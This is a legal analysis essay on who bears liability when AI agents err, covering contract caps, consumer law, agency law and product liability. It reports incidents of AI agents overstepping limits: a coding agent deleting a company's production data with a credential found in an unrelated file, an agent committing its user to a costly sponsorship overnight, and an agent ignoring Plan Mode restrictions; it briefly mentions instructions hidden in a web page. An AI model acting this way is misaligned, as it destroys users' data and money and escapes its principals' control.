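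The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. It sent Railway a single deletion command, which took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data. The newest backup Crane could then recover was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

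Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The command is much better evidence, and Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms it in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees that the agent used a token with access to the whole account and that the deletion took effect at once. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but programs that sent the same command directly had no such window. Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict a token, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits that the option wasn't obvious in the creation process.

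Crane wrote the post before Railway recovered the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway's chief executive told ABC News his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. PocketOS therefore kept its database but lost a weekend of normal business, staff time and perhaps some customers' goodwill. Standard contracts exclude most of these losses.

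**Anysphere** had a clause for almost exactly this event. In the wording ConductAtlas captured on 30 April in *Auto-Code Execution Risk Assumption*, users who turn on automatic code execution accept "all risks", including data loss, and must arrange their own safeguards and monitoring. ConductAtlas later withheld the clause from its published record, but the same words appear in the September copy of Cursor's *Terms of Service*, so they were probably in force in April. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had turned the feature on. If it hadn't, and the agent ran the command without asking, the clause wouldn't apply. Anysphere could still point to a broader clause from June 2025, which leaves users with all risks of using the AI's suggestions (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*).

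The September terms also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, and cap liability for all other losses at the greater of $100 and six months' fees. A firm paying $200 a month could recover at most $1,200. The April cap was probably the same, since the summary of later changes in ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* (2026) does not mention the cap. In August, Anysphere replaced arbitration with lawsuits in the courts of two Texas counties, and applied this change to disputes regardless of when they arose. If PocketOS kept using Cursor, Anysphere could argue that PocketOS had accepted the change.

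PocketOS' best argument would be that Anysphere broke a specific promise. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that "can stop" commands that would destroy a production environment. Anysphere would answer that "can stop" doesn't promise to stop every such command, and that its terms are the entire agreement. Crane also cites a Cursor employee who admitted in December 2025 to a critical bug in enforcing Plan Mode, a setting meant to stop the agent from changing anything without approval. That admission would help show that Anysphere knew its agent could ignore restrictions, though it concerned a different safeguard.

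Railway's standard terms include a liability cap and an arbitration clause, according to its own summary. Under its more detailed agreement for large customers, the *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026), customers must make their own backups, neither side pays for lost data or the cost of recovering it, and total liability is capped at twelve months' fees. Those limits do not apply to gross negligence. If PocketOS had this agreement, it would argue that Railway was grossly negligent to offer an undo button to people but not to programs while inviting customers to connect AI agents.

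Another customer had lost a database through the same command on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee confirmed that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The argument is stronger if Railway knew of that loss before 24 April. But the employee also quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that the command would permanently delete the volume and its data. A company that builds a dangerous command, documents it and keeps emergency backups may be careless, but a court would probably hesitate to call its conduct an extreme departure from reasonable care.

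Anthropic may have had no contract with PocketOS, because its *Commercial Terms of Service* bind customers who hold its access keys, and PocketOS used Claude through Cursor. If PocketOS had connected its own key, the terms would have capped Anthropic's liability at twelve months' fees and excluded lost profits and data, in the version that ConductAtlas recorded. Without a contract, PocketOS would have to prove that Anthropic was careless and persuade the court that deleted data counts as damaged property. If the court saw only economic loss, the claim would probably fail even without a disclaimer.

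PocketOS could therefore expect to recover very little from any of the three unless it proved gross negligence or a broken promise. Even a claim below the caps might fail, because the exclusions cover most of its losses.

### Consumers in the EU and the UK

A consumer in Dublin or Leeds has much better protection. Under the EU's 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a consumer contract term that was not individually negotiated is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, including limits on liability for a consumer's death or injury and terms that "inappropriately" limit a consumer's rights when the company performs badly. The annex is only a guide, so a court must still assess each clause in context.

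An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that national courts may not rewrite one to make it fair. This gives providers a reason to set moderate limits, because a company that caps its liability at $100 may end up with no cap at all, even though a court might have accepted a higher one.

EU law also limits "as is" clauses. Under a 2019 directive on digital content and services, a service must have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect, taking the provider's advertising into account. The provider can depart from that standard only if it tells the consumer specifically which characteristic falls short and the consumer separately accepts this, so a sentence in the general terms isn't enough. The directive entitles consumers to have the service fixed, get a price reduction or end the contract, but leaves compensation for other losses to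 national law.

In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 bans some clauses outright. Under section 57, a company can't exclude its duty to perform a service with reasonable care and skill. It can cap what it pays for a breach, but the cap can't be lower than the price of the service, and any higher cap must pass a fairness test much like the EU's. Section 31 prevents sellers of goods from excluding their duties on quality and fitness, which would matter for an agent built into a household robot. Under section 65, a company can't use a term or notice to limit its liability for death or injury caused by negligence, and consumers don't accept a risk merely because they knew of the term or notice.

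Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of a Leeds resident's tax records, which cost £2,000 to rebuild, and its provider caps liability at the £120 he has paid. The cap may satisfy section 57, because he can get his money back, but still fail the fairness test. Even if the cap fails, he has to show that the provider didn't take reasonable care, and the agent's mistake doesn't prove that on its own. If the provider markets its service in the UK, a clause choosing California law usually won't deprive him of these protections. The same is true for consumers in the EU.

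### Business users and negotiated contracts

None of this would help the cleaning firm's owner if she lived in Leeds, because she uses the agent for her business. Between businesses, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 bans exclusions of liability for death or injury caused by negligence, and requires many other exclusions in standard terms to be reasonable. In *St Albans v. ICL* (1996), a software error led a council to overestimate its population and set a local tax too low. The courts refused to enforce the supplier's £100,000 cap on liability, partly because the supplier was well insured. In *Watford Electronics v. Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap between two experienced companies of similar bargaining power. The owner seems to have less bargaining power than either of those companies, but a provider that chooses California law for its business customers can usually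 avoid the Act.

The EU directive on unfair terms doesn't protect businesses, and national laws vary. German courts are unusually strict and review standard terms between companies too.

In the US and elsewhere, large customers protect themselves mainly by negotiating. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), published ten weeks before the PocketOS deletion, gives a coding agent deleting a database as an example of the harm that standard contracts exclude. It advises customers to seek warranties written for AI, wider indemnities, higher caps, better cover for important losses, and rights to audit the agent and have its behaviour explained. It also warns that buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not get any of these terms.

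Even an unnegotiated business contract can protect a customer better than consumer terms. Reworked reports that the major enterprise AI providers typically cap damages at the previous twelve months' fees. A company that spends $500,000 a year could then recover up to that amount, though a serious outage might cost more. Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* also promises that Cursor will "perform substantially in accordance with the Documentation". A customer with that promise could treat the description of "Destructive Guardrails" as part of the contract, whereas an ordinary subscriber would first have to overcome an "as is" clause. The agreement still leaves the risks of automatic execution with the customer.

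Proskauer's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that developers would be unlikely to promise reliability in the near term. That has largely proved right, since a promise that an agent will work as its manual describes doesn't guarantee that it won't make costly mistakes.

The table gives the likely result for a user who validly accepted a standard exclusion or cap. The last column applies if English law governs the contract.

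| Type of loss | US consumer | US business | EU or UK consumer | UK business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent works badly | Usually holds; some states bar it for consumer goods | Holds | Probably fails | Holds if reasonable |
| Financial loss, such as an unwanted order | Probably holds | Holds | Full exclusion probably fails; a cap may hold if fair | Holds if reasonable |
| Lost data | Probably holds | Holds | Full exclusion probably fails; a cap may hold if fair | Holds if reasonable |
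| Injury to the user through negligence | Doubtful; varies by state | Varies by state | Fails | Fails |
| Loss from the provider's gross negligence | Fails in many states | Fails in many states | Probably fails | Holds only if reasonable, which is hard to show |
| Loss the provider caused on purpose | Fails | Fails | Fails | Almost certainly fails |

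## When an agent buys or agrees to the wrong thing

If the cleaning firm's owner could refuse to pay for the extra gloves, she would have little to claim from the provider. The provider's terms can't determine whether she can refuse, because the glove supplier is not a party to them. If the agent's order counts as her contract, she must pay unless she can undo the order or get the payment back.

### How software can make a contract for its user

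Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) lets programs, which the Act calls "electronic agents", form contracts that no person has reviewed. The Act applies in every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act's drafters explain that the intention a contract needs comes from the way people program and use the machine.

Section 9 addresses whose contract it is by attributing an electronic message to a person if the message was that person's act. The official comment counts the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. In one of its examples, which is close to the glove order, someone programs a computer to buy goods when stock reaches a set level, and the computer sends a purchase order in that person's name. The drafters regarded such a program as a tool and its user as generally responsible for the results.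 They wrote that courts could adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if programs came to act autonomously, but did not say whether users should then be more or less responsible.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 goes less far. Its text, published by govinfo as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't explain when an action is attributable, so a New York court would have to look to general contract law and agency law, which governs people who act for others.

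In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal. Suppose the owner, as principal, had told an employee, her agent, to order 40 boxes of gloves and he ordered 400. He had actual authority, meaning her permission, for only 40. But if she had introduced him to the supplier as the person who does the ordering, he had apparent authority for the larger order, because her conduct led the supplier reasonably to believe that he could place it. And if she learned of the mistake and used the extra gloves anyway, she would have ratified the order, meaning approved it afterwards. Either apparent authority or ratification would bind her to pay for all 400 boxes.

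Software can't be a legal agent, which is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, owes them duties and can be sued for breaching them. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way nobody expected. In a Stanford Law School analysis of shopping agents, Diana Stern and Dazza Greenwood suggest that the provider might be the user's legal agent instead, since it is a company and operates the software. The provider would then have to act in the user's interests and within her instructions, which is why some business terms deny any such relationship.

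If the program is treated as a tool, its user is bound by every order it places, including mistaken ones, but if it is treated like an employee, she is bound only by orders that she authorised, appeared to authorise or later approved. Lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit expect courts to ask whether whoever deployed the agent authorised its conduct, according to PYMNTS. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* describes a similar test in European law. The choice rarely matters for ordinary purchases, because a supplier that receives a normal order from the user's account, paid for with her card, has good reason to think she approved it. It matters more when an order is so strange that a careful seller would ask whether she meant to place it.

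### Undoing a mistaken order

Even if the order binds the owner, UETA might let her undo it. Section 10, which Colorado enacted as *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 24-71.3-110*, first covers parties who have agreed on a procedure for catching errors. If only one party follows the procedure, that party can cancel a human or machine error that the other would have caught by following it. For example, the owner could cancel if the supplier had agreed to phone her about any order above 100 boxes but didn't. But few shoppers have such an agreement with a shop.

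The section also protects an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with the other side's program. That person can undo the transaction if:

- the program gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error;
- they promptly tell the other side about the error and that they did not intend to be bound;
- they take reasonable steps to return what they received;
- they have not used it or benefited from it.

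Contract terms, including a supplier's "all sales final" clause, can't remove this right. If the owner had typed 400 herself on a website that accepted the order instantly, she could email the supplier that day and send back the unopened boxes. If her firm is a company, though, the supplier might object that the buyer was not an individual.

The right to reverse a transaction probably doesn't cover a mistake by the user's own agent. Stern and Greenwood assume that it does in their Stanford Law School analysis, writing that users can reverse a transaction if their shopping agent gave them no means to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* correctly says that UETA applies when shopping agents make errors, but that doesn't settle which UETA rule applies.

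The wording counts against Stern and Greenwood's position. The right covers an error "made by the individual" when dealing with someone else's program, but the owner made no error, because she asked for 40 boxes. According to the official comment, this rule applies only to errors made by individuals, and the general law of mistake usually governs errors by an electronic agent.

The best argument for the broader reading is the rule's purpose. The comment says the rule should encourage businesses that use electronic agents to build in safeguards, and the provider of a shopping agent can do that as easily as a shop can. The user is arguably also "dealing with" the provider's program when she gives it instructions, but that would at most cancel her instruction to the provider. The supplier would still have a contract and her money. Nevada's version is easier to read broadly because it omits the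 words "by the individual", as Public.Law's *NRS 719.270* shows. A Nevada buyer could argue that it covers an error her agent made in dealing with the supplier's program. Stern and Greenwood themselves call the implications of these rules "largely untested".

A confirmation screen usually defeats the right even when a person made the mistake. The official comment gives such a screen as an example of an opportunity to correct an error. If the supplier's checkout page showed 400 boxes and the owner's agent clicked through it, the owner could argue that only software had that opportunity. But a court would probably side with the supplier, which did what the comment recommends and may not have known that no person saw the screen. Stern and Greenwood advise providers to add their own review step, and say that a user who could have corrected an error there but didn't has arguably adopted the transaction.

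Under the remaining option, the general law of mistake, a US court can release one party from a contract if her mistake concerned a basic assumption, made the deal materially worse for her, and was not a risk she had to bear. She must also show either that the other side had reason to know of the mistake or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. If the owner had ordered 40 boxes every month for two years, an order for 400 might have given the supplier reason to suspect an error. Stern and Greenwood describe an agent that books a hotel in Paris, France, for a conference in Paris, Texas. If the agent's note to the hotel mentioned the Texas conference, the hotel should perhaps have noticed the error.

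Stern and Greenwood also ask whether a provider's disclaimer could place the risk of mistake on the user. The supplier shouldn't be able to rely on that disclaimer. However, a court can also assign the risk to whichever party it thinks should reasonably bear it, and the supplier would argue that this is the user, who chose to shop through an agent known to make errors.

Consumers in the EU and UK often don't need these arguments, because they can return most goods bought online within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. This right doesn't cover business purchases or flights and hotels booked for particular dates.

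### The Davos sponsorship

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a March 2026 *New York Times* report of a more expensive mistake. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

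Under US agency principles, Heyneman would have a good argument that he never gave the agent actual authority to offer a sponsorship, since he had asked for a talk or meetings. Apparent authority is harder to assess, because it depends on what he himself led the businessman to believe. If he let the agent write from his account in his name, the businessman could reasonably have thought Heyneman was making the offer. Heyneman could reply that anyone promised a five-figure sum overnight should have asked for a signature. His case would be weaker if a court treated the agent purely as a tool, because the promise would then count as his own.

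His objection the next morning makes ratification unlikely. He would have been safer saying that the agent had no authority to agree, since "I can't pay" might sound like an admission that he owed the money. He later paid to get into the event, which doesn't show that he approved the sponsorship. But because the organisers could keep him out of an event he wanted to attend, he still lost money on a deal that might not have been enforceable.

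Yao compares such an agent to an independent contractor because the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. Yao would therefore often hold the developer or deploying company responsible if it allowed large commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to sign deals could share the blame. The comparison comes from tort law, where it helps decide who pays for harm a contractor causes, so it is more useful for a claim by Heyneman against the provider. It is less useful for the businessman's claim to 24,000 francs, because even an independent contractor can bind a client who appears to have authorised the deal. If the provider's terms were like Anthropic's, their liability cap could reduce a successful claim by Heyneman to about $100.

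### A holiday on the wrong dates

In many mistaken purchases, no one disputes that the agent was authorized to pay. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines asking an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent stays within budget but books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts the airline agent's offer to remove the checked bags. The airline and the hotel deliver what the agent ordered.

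If the family paid by debit card, the bank would treat the flights as authorised under US Regulation E, which protects account holders against unauthorised transfers. These are transfers that someone else makes without actual authority and that don't benefit the account holder. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the account holder gave the card details, even if that person exceeded their instructions, until the account holder tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The bank could treat the flights as authorised either by regarding the agent as the family's tool or by regarding the provider as the party that received the card details.

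Credit cards offer more rights, but these don't fit the mistake much better. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use by someone with apparent authority counts as authorised. Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods or services that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, but the airline and hotel did deliver as agreed. A consumer who has a legal defence against the seller can often raise it against the card company too, if she has tried to resolve the problem with the seller and still owes the money, subject to limits on the size of the purchase and the seller's location. This rule could help the family if the law of mistake released them from the flight contract, but it creates no separate right to cancel.

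OpenAI's terms send users to their bank, but the bank usually has no legal duty to refund the money for an error like this one, though it may choose to help, or the card network's rules may go further than the law. The cleaning firm's owner would have even fewer rights, because Regulation E and most of the credit card dispute rules protect only consumers. A family that checks the booking the same day may do better with the airline, since US airlines generally allow free cancellation within 24 hours of booking if the flight is at least a week away.

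### Approving each purchase or only the instruction

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service for dots, on 13 November 2026 for US subscribers to its Pro plan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet to let agents pay without seeing the user's card details and to require a security check for every purchase. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. This creates a record of what the user authorised. The card's protections still apply to "eligible disputes", such as one over a defective item, and the seller handles returns.

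This step would have given the owner a chance to notice the 400 boxes before paying, though people may not check such screens carefully. If she approved the order anyway, the supplier, the bank and OpenAI could all cite her approval. For the holiday, much would depend on what the screen showed. A user who approves flights with the dates clearly displayed has authorised those dates. If the screen showed only "four return flights" and a price, her approval would be much weaker evidence that she accepted the wrong weekend or the loss of the bags.

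Having to approve payments might not have helped Heyneman, whose agent promised money before anyone paid. Yao proposes that agents seek confirmation before any action that is "financially material, or legally consequential", which would include such a promise.

Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits such as a budget, a type of purchase or a time period. Wagman, who founded an AI company, welcomes the change and calls an agent that needs approval for every purchase "a faster checkout button".

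If users approved only the initial instruction, the family would lose their chance to catch the wrong weekend before paying. The bank would still treat any payment within the limits as authorised. The family would have better evidence against the provider, because they could use the record to show that they had asked for different dates and never approved the booking. But in the US, a valid responsibility clause and liability cap could limit them to recovering a small part of the cost.

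Better records could also affect the family's case against the airline. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses cryptographically signed "mandates" to record what a user asked for and approved. Wagman objects that a signature can't prove that the agent understood the request, and proposes adding conditions that the seller's system could check, such as a ban on making non-refundable bookings without asking the user. An airline that could read the family's dates would struggle to claim that it reasonably believed the agent could book another weekend. Current systems may not give sellers that information. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, reports that OpenAI asks websites to recognise signed requests from bots. An airline can learn from such a request that software is placing the order, but not which weekend the family wanted.

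## Product liability and the limits of contract terms

A clause that makes a user responsible for a $3,600 mistake may not protect the provider if the agent injures someone. Suppose a retired man asks an agent to cut his heating bill, and it turns the heating off on a freezing night. He is hospitalized with hypothermia, and a burst pipe ruins his carpets. Under the provider's terms, he is responsible for the agent's actions and can recover at most $120. In most US states, neither term would defeat a product liability claim for his injury, but he would have to show that the agent is a product and that it was defective.

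### The three kinds of defect

US product liability is mainly state law, but courts rely heavily on the Restatements. These are published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and set out case law as rules. Section 402A of the second Restatement of Torts made sellers strictly liable for defective products. The *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* superseded that section and divided defects into three categories. The newer Restatement doesn't bind any state's courts (Blitch and Schock, 1998), and Florida, for example, still uses section 402A.

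A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design. The Congressional Research Service (2014) gives damaged or incorrectly assembled products as examples. The seller is liable for these defects no matter how careful it was. Few agent errors are manufacturing defects, because every user gets the same model and a bad decision is usually one the model could always have made.

A product has a warnings defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without them. The man could argue that nobody told him the agent might turn the heating off completely.

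His best claim is probably for a design defect. Under the third Restatement, he must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it. Suppose 100,000 households let this agent control their heating, and each winter it injures four people at an average cost of $50,000. If a minimum temperature that the agent can't override would cost $30,000 to build and prevent most of that $200,000 in yearly harm, leaving it out is hard to defend. Making users approve every temperature change would also prevent injuries, but at an hour per household it would take 100,000 hours a year and remove much of the reason for having an agent. Juries don't calculate this precisely, but they hear this kind of evidence. Lawyers call this strict liability, but it is close to negligence because the question is whether the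 maker should have chosen a different design.

Some states require less proof. According to Steenson's *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (1998), a claimant in Minnesota need not prove that a feasible alternative existed. A California claimant can show instead that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiffs in *Raine*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, make that argument about ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The argument may be harder to make about agents, since few people yet know how safe an agent ought to be.

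### What section 18 covers

Under section 18 of the third Restatement, a seller's disclaimer, a limit on remedies or a buyer's waiver cannot bar or reduce a valid product liability claim against a commercial seller of new products for harm to persons. Its forerunner, comment m to section 402A, also prevents disclaimers and other agreements from affecting the consumer's claim, and it frees the claim from the Uniform Commercial Code's warranty rules in a passage that Sophia's *Problems with Strict Products Liability* quotes. The usual justification is that ordinary buyers lack the information and bargaining power to negotiate a fair limit. This applies strongly to agents, because the provider has test results that its users have never seen.

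The man could therefore recover his hospital bills and compensation for his pain in full, despite the cap. His claim for the carpets is less certain, because the Restatement treats them as "other property" and leaves courts to decide when a contract can limit such a claim. Courts enforce these limits more readily between businesses. A higher gas bill or a wasted subscription is pure economic loss, so his contract usually governs any claim for it. The same would apply to the cleaning firm's 400 boxes of gloves.

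Product liability may also not cover purely psychological harm. In *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a 2025 case about gambling addiction, a federal court applying New York law held that product liability theories require physical injury, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

A company can't suffer a personal injury, so section 18 of the Restatement gives business users little protection, though an employee whom the agent injures could rely on it. The Restatement also leaves open whether consumers with full information and real bargaining power, for example through a strong consumer group, could accept limits on liability in exchange for something else. Most courts don't hold sellers of used products strictly liable, as Ausness notes, so buyers get less protection, which could matter for a second-hand household robot. A hobbyist who shares free code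 isn't a commercial seller, but a company offering a free plan to attract customers probably counts as a commercial distributor.

Nor does section 18 clearly override an arbitration clause. The man might keep his whole claim and still have to argue it in private.

### Whether an agent is a product

The Restatement (Third) of Torts defines a product as tangible personal property sold for use or consumption. It excludes services but includes other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them in a way sufficiently similar to tangible personal property.

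Providers can argue that an agent is a service because it runs on their servers and users pay for access. Berbari and Laws cite a New York federal court that described Amazon's website as "a provider of services". Providers can also argue that a model produces speech. Courts have long refused to apply strict liability to ideas and words, partly because publishers would otherwise be afraid to print anything a reader might act on. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on a guidebook, and the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in the book were not a product. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might be treated the same way as the charts.

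*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the leading decision on a generative AI system. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, became attached to chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones* and killed himself in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of them. His mother sued the chatbots' maker, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service and its output was protected speech.

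The judge distinguished the chatbot app from what its characters had said. She relied on a Florida case in which a Lyft driver, allegedly distracted by the company's app, hit someone. That court treated Lyft's app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app rather than an idea it expressed. Sewell's mother complained about both the content of conversations and design choices, including the failure to confirm users' ages and the characters' human mannerisms. The judge held that the chatbot app was a product to the extent that her claims arose from such design defects. The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the app's output was speech. She noted Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubt about whether a company makes an expressive choice when it hands a decision to a language model.

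*Garcia* is a weak precedent. The judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow her reading of Florida law. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, reported that a settlement was likely, and Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, says Character.AI settled. No appeal court therefore reviewed her reasoning in that case.

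The main 2026 rulings on AI systems leave open whether such a system is a product. In February, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped twelve suits against OpenAI but decided only how to manage them. In April, a federal judge let a strict liability suit proceed alongside a related state case. The suit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself after using ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge doubted the state case would resolve every issue, but that doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product. In July, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false statements by its chatbot, according to Claims Journal (2026), but his claim was for defamation, which doesn't require a product.

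The companies still contest the point. In May, Google argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuited to product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). OpenAI has told a Florida court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Social media litigation gives them some support. A California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the court would not extend product liability to their platforms. A claimant can therefore win over a harmful design without showing that software is a product, but only by proving negligence.

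The speech argument is considerably weaker for agents. A command to turn off the heating does damage without anyone reading it or being persuaded by it, as a faulty thermostat would. An email that reveals door codes is made of words, but the harm comes from disclosing the codes to the wrong person. The service argument remains stronger, because a hosted agent depends on the provider's computers at every step. Even so, Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes courts moving towards tests based on a system's function and design. If judges apply those tests, the man's claim should not depend on whether the faulty software ran in his thermostat or in a data centre.

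### Safer designs for agents

Claimants will struggle to propose a better model, because it is hard to show which change to its billions of parameters would have prevented a particular mistake. They can more easily point to missing controls around the model. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) observes that plaintiffs already target guardrails, defaults and escalation pathways to frame their cases as disputes about products rather than content.

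Spending limits are feasible, since OpenAI already makes users approve each purchase in ChatGPT Wallet and expects to add budgets. But overspending alone causes only economic loss, so a missing spending limit rarely supports a product liability claim. A quantity limit would matter more for an agent that orders medicine, because ten times the intended amount could kill someone.

The PocketOS deletion offers unusually good evidence that making actions reversible is practical. Railway already let customers undo a deletion made through its website, but not one made by a program. A maker can hardly call a safer design impractical when it uses that design elsewhere in the same product. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, but software can hold a message to a new recipient for ten minutes before sending it.

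In the same incident, Cursor's agent was not separated from live data, since it could reach the production database with a stray token. A safer agent could use only the credentials the user had assigned to the job. Anysphere, Cursor's maker, could answer that programmers want an agent that can search a whole project, and that PocketOS left the token there. PocketOS also lost data rather than suffering an injury, so section 18 would not remove Cursor's liability cap.

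A check before risky steps is also feasible. OpenAI found that extra confirmation and automated review reduced unintended outcomes with GPT-6 Astra. But a claimant must show that the check would have prevented the particular harm. If the agent had asked the man at 2 a.m. whether to turn off the heating, he would have been asleep. Even if he had been awake, after a few weeks of such prompts he might have approved it without reading. A fixed minimum temperature doesn't depend on his attention, so it is a better alternative to put before a jury.

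The Restatement judges a design as of the time of sale, so a control that became practical only later doesn't prove an earlier defect. Federal courts generally bar claimants from using a repair made after an accident to prove a defect, but claimants can use it to show that the repair was feasible if the maker denies that.

### Misuse and shared fault

Under Section 18, a provider cannot enforce its disclaimer against an injured user, but it can still cite its instruction to check the agent's work and ask for a lower award because the user shares the blame. Under the Restatement approach, though, a buyer usually has no reason to expect a defect in a new product and is not at fault merely for failing to look for one. An agent's user has more reason to be careful, because the provider warns in its terms that the agent makes mistakes. But the man could reply that the provider advertised an agent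 that works while he sleeps. His position would be much worse if he had woken in a cold house, seen that the agent had turned off the heating, and gone back to bed. Knowingly and unreasonably accepting a danger is a defence in some states and a reason to reduce the award in others.

Misuse defeats a claim more reliably when the maker could not have foreseen it. Leaving an agent unattended is plainly foreseeable, but a provider does not always have to design for someone rewriting the agent's software to remove the minimum temperature. In *Jones v. Ryobi* (1994), a worker lost a design claim because someone had removed the guard from a printing press after its sale.

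A user who switches off approval prompts with a setting the provider supplied falls between those two cases. The provider would argue that the user chose to accept the risk. A New York claimant could cite *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), in which the state's highest court let a claim over a forklift proceed even though its guard had been removed, because the maker had arguably designed the forklift to be used without it. A court might reason the same way about a convenient "never ask again" button.

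### The EU directive

From 9 December 2026, the European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), expressly treats software as a product. It replaces a 1985 directive that didn't mention software. According to Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024), the new rules cover AI systems and software as a service, so a provider can't avoid them by running the agent on its own servers. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

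Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, so the claimant need not propose a safer design, though a good one would help. The provider may have to disclose evidence, such as the agent's logs, once the claimant makes a plausible case. If the provider refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely, unless the provider rebuts the presumption.

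No contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. The 1985 directive contained a similar ban, but the important change for agents is that the ban now clearly covers software. The retired man in Dublin could recover for his hypothermia and his carpets regardless of the provider's terms. He could not recover for a higher gas bill alone, because the directive covers financial loss only when it results from injury, damage to property or loss of data.

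The directive goes further than US law in covering data but leaves a large gap. If an agent destroys a family's only copies of their photographs, the directive covers the cost of recovering them. It excludes data used for professional purposes, and only natural persons can claim, so a company like PocketOS in Dublin would get nothing. Physical property is excluded only if it is used "exclusively" for professional purposes, but the exclusion for data omits that word. A freelance designer could therefore claim for a laptop used for both work and family life, but probably not for a folder of files used for both.

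A court may still reduce or refuse compensation because of the injured person's own fault, but not because someone else contributed to the harm. If a defective agent follows instructions that a criminal hid in a web page, the provider owes the victim the full amount and must itself pursue the criminal.

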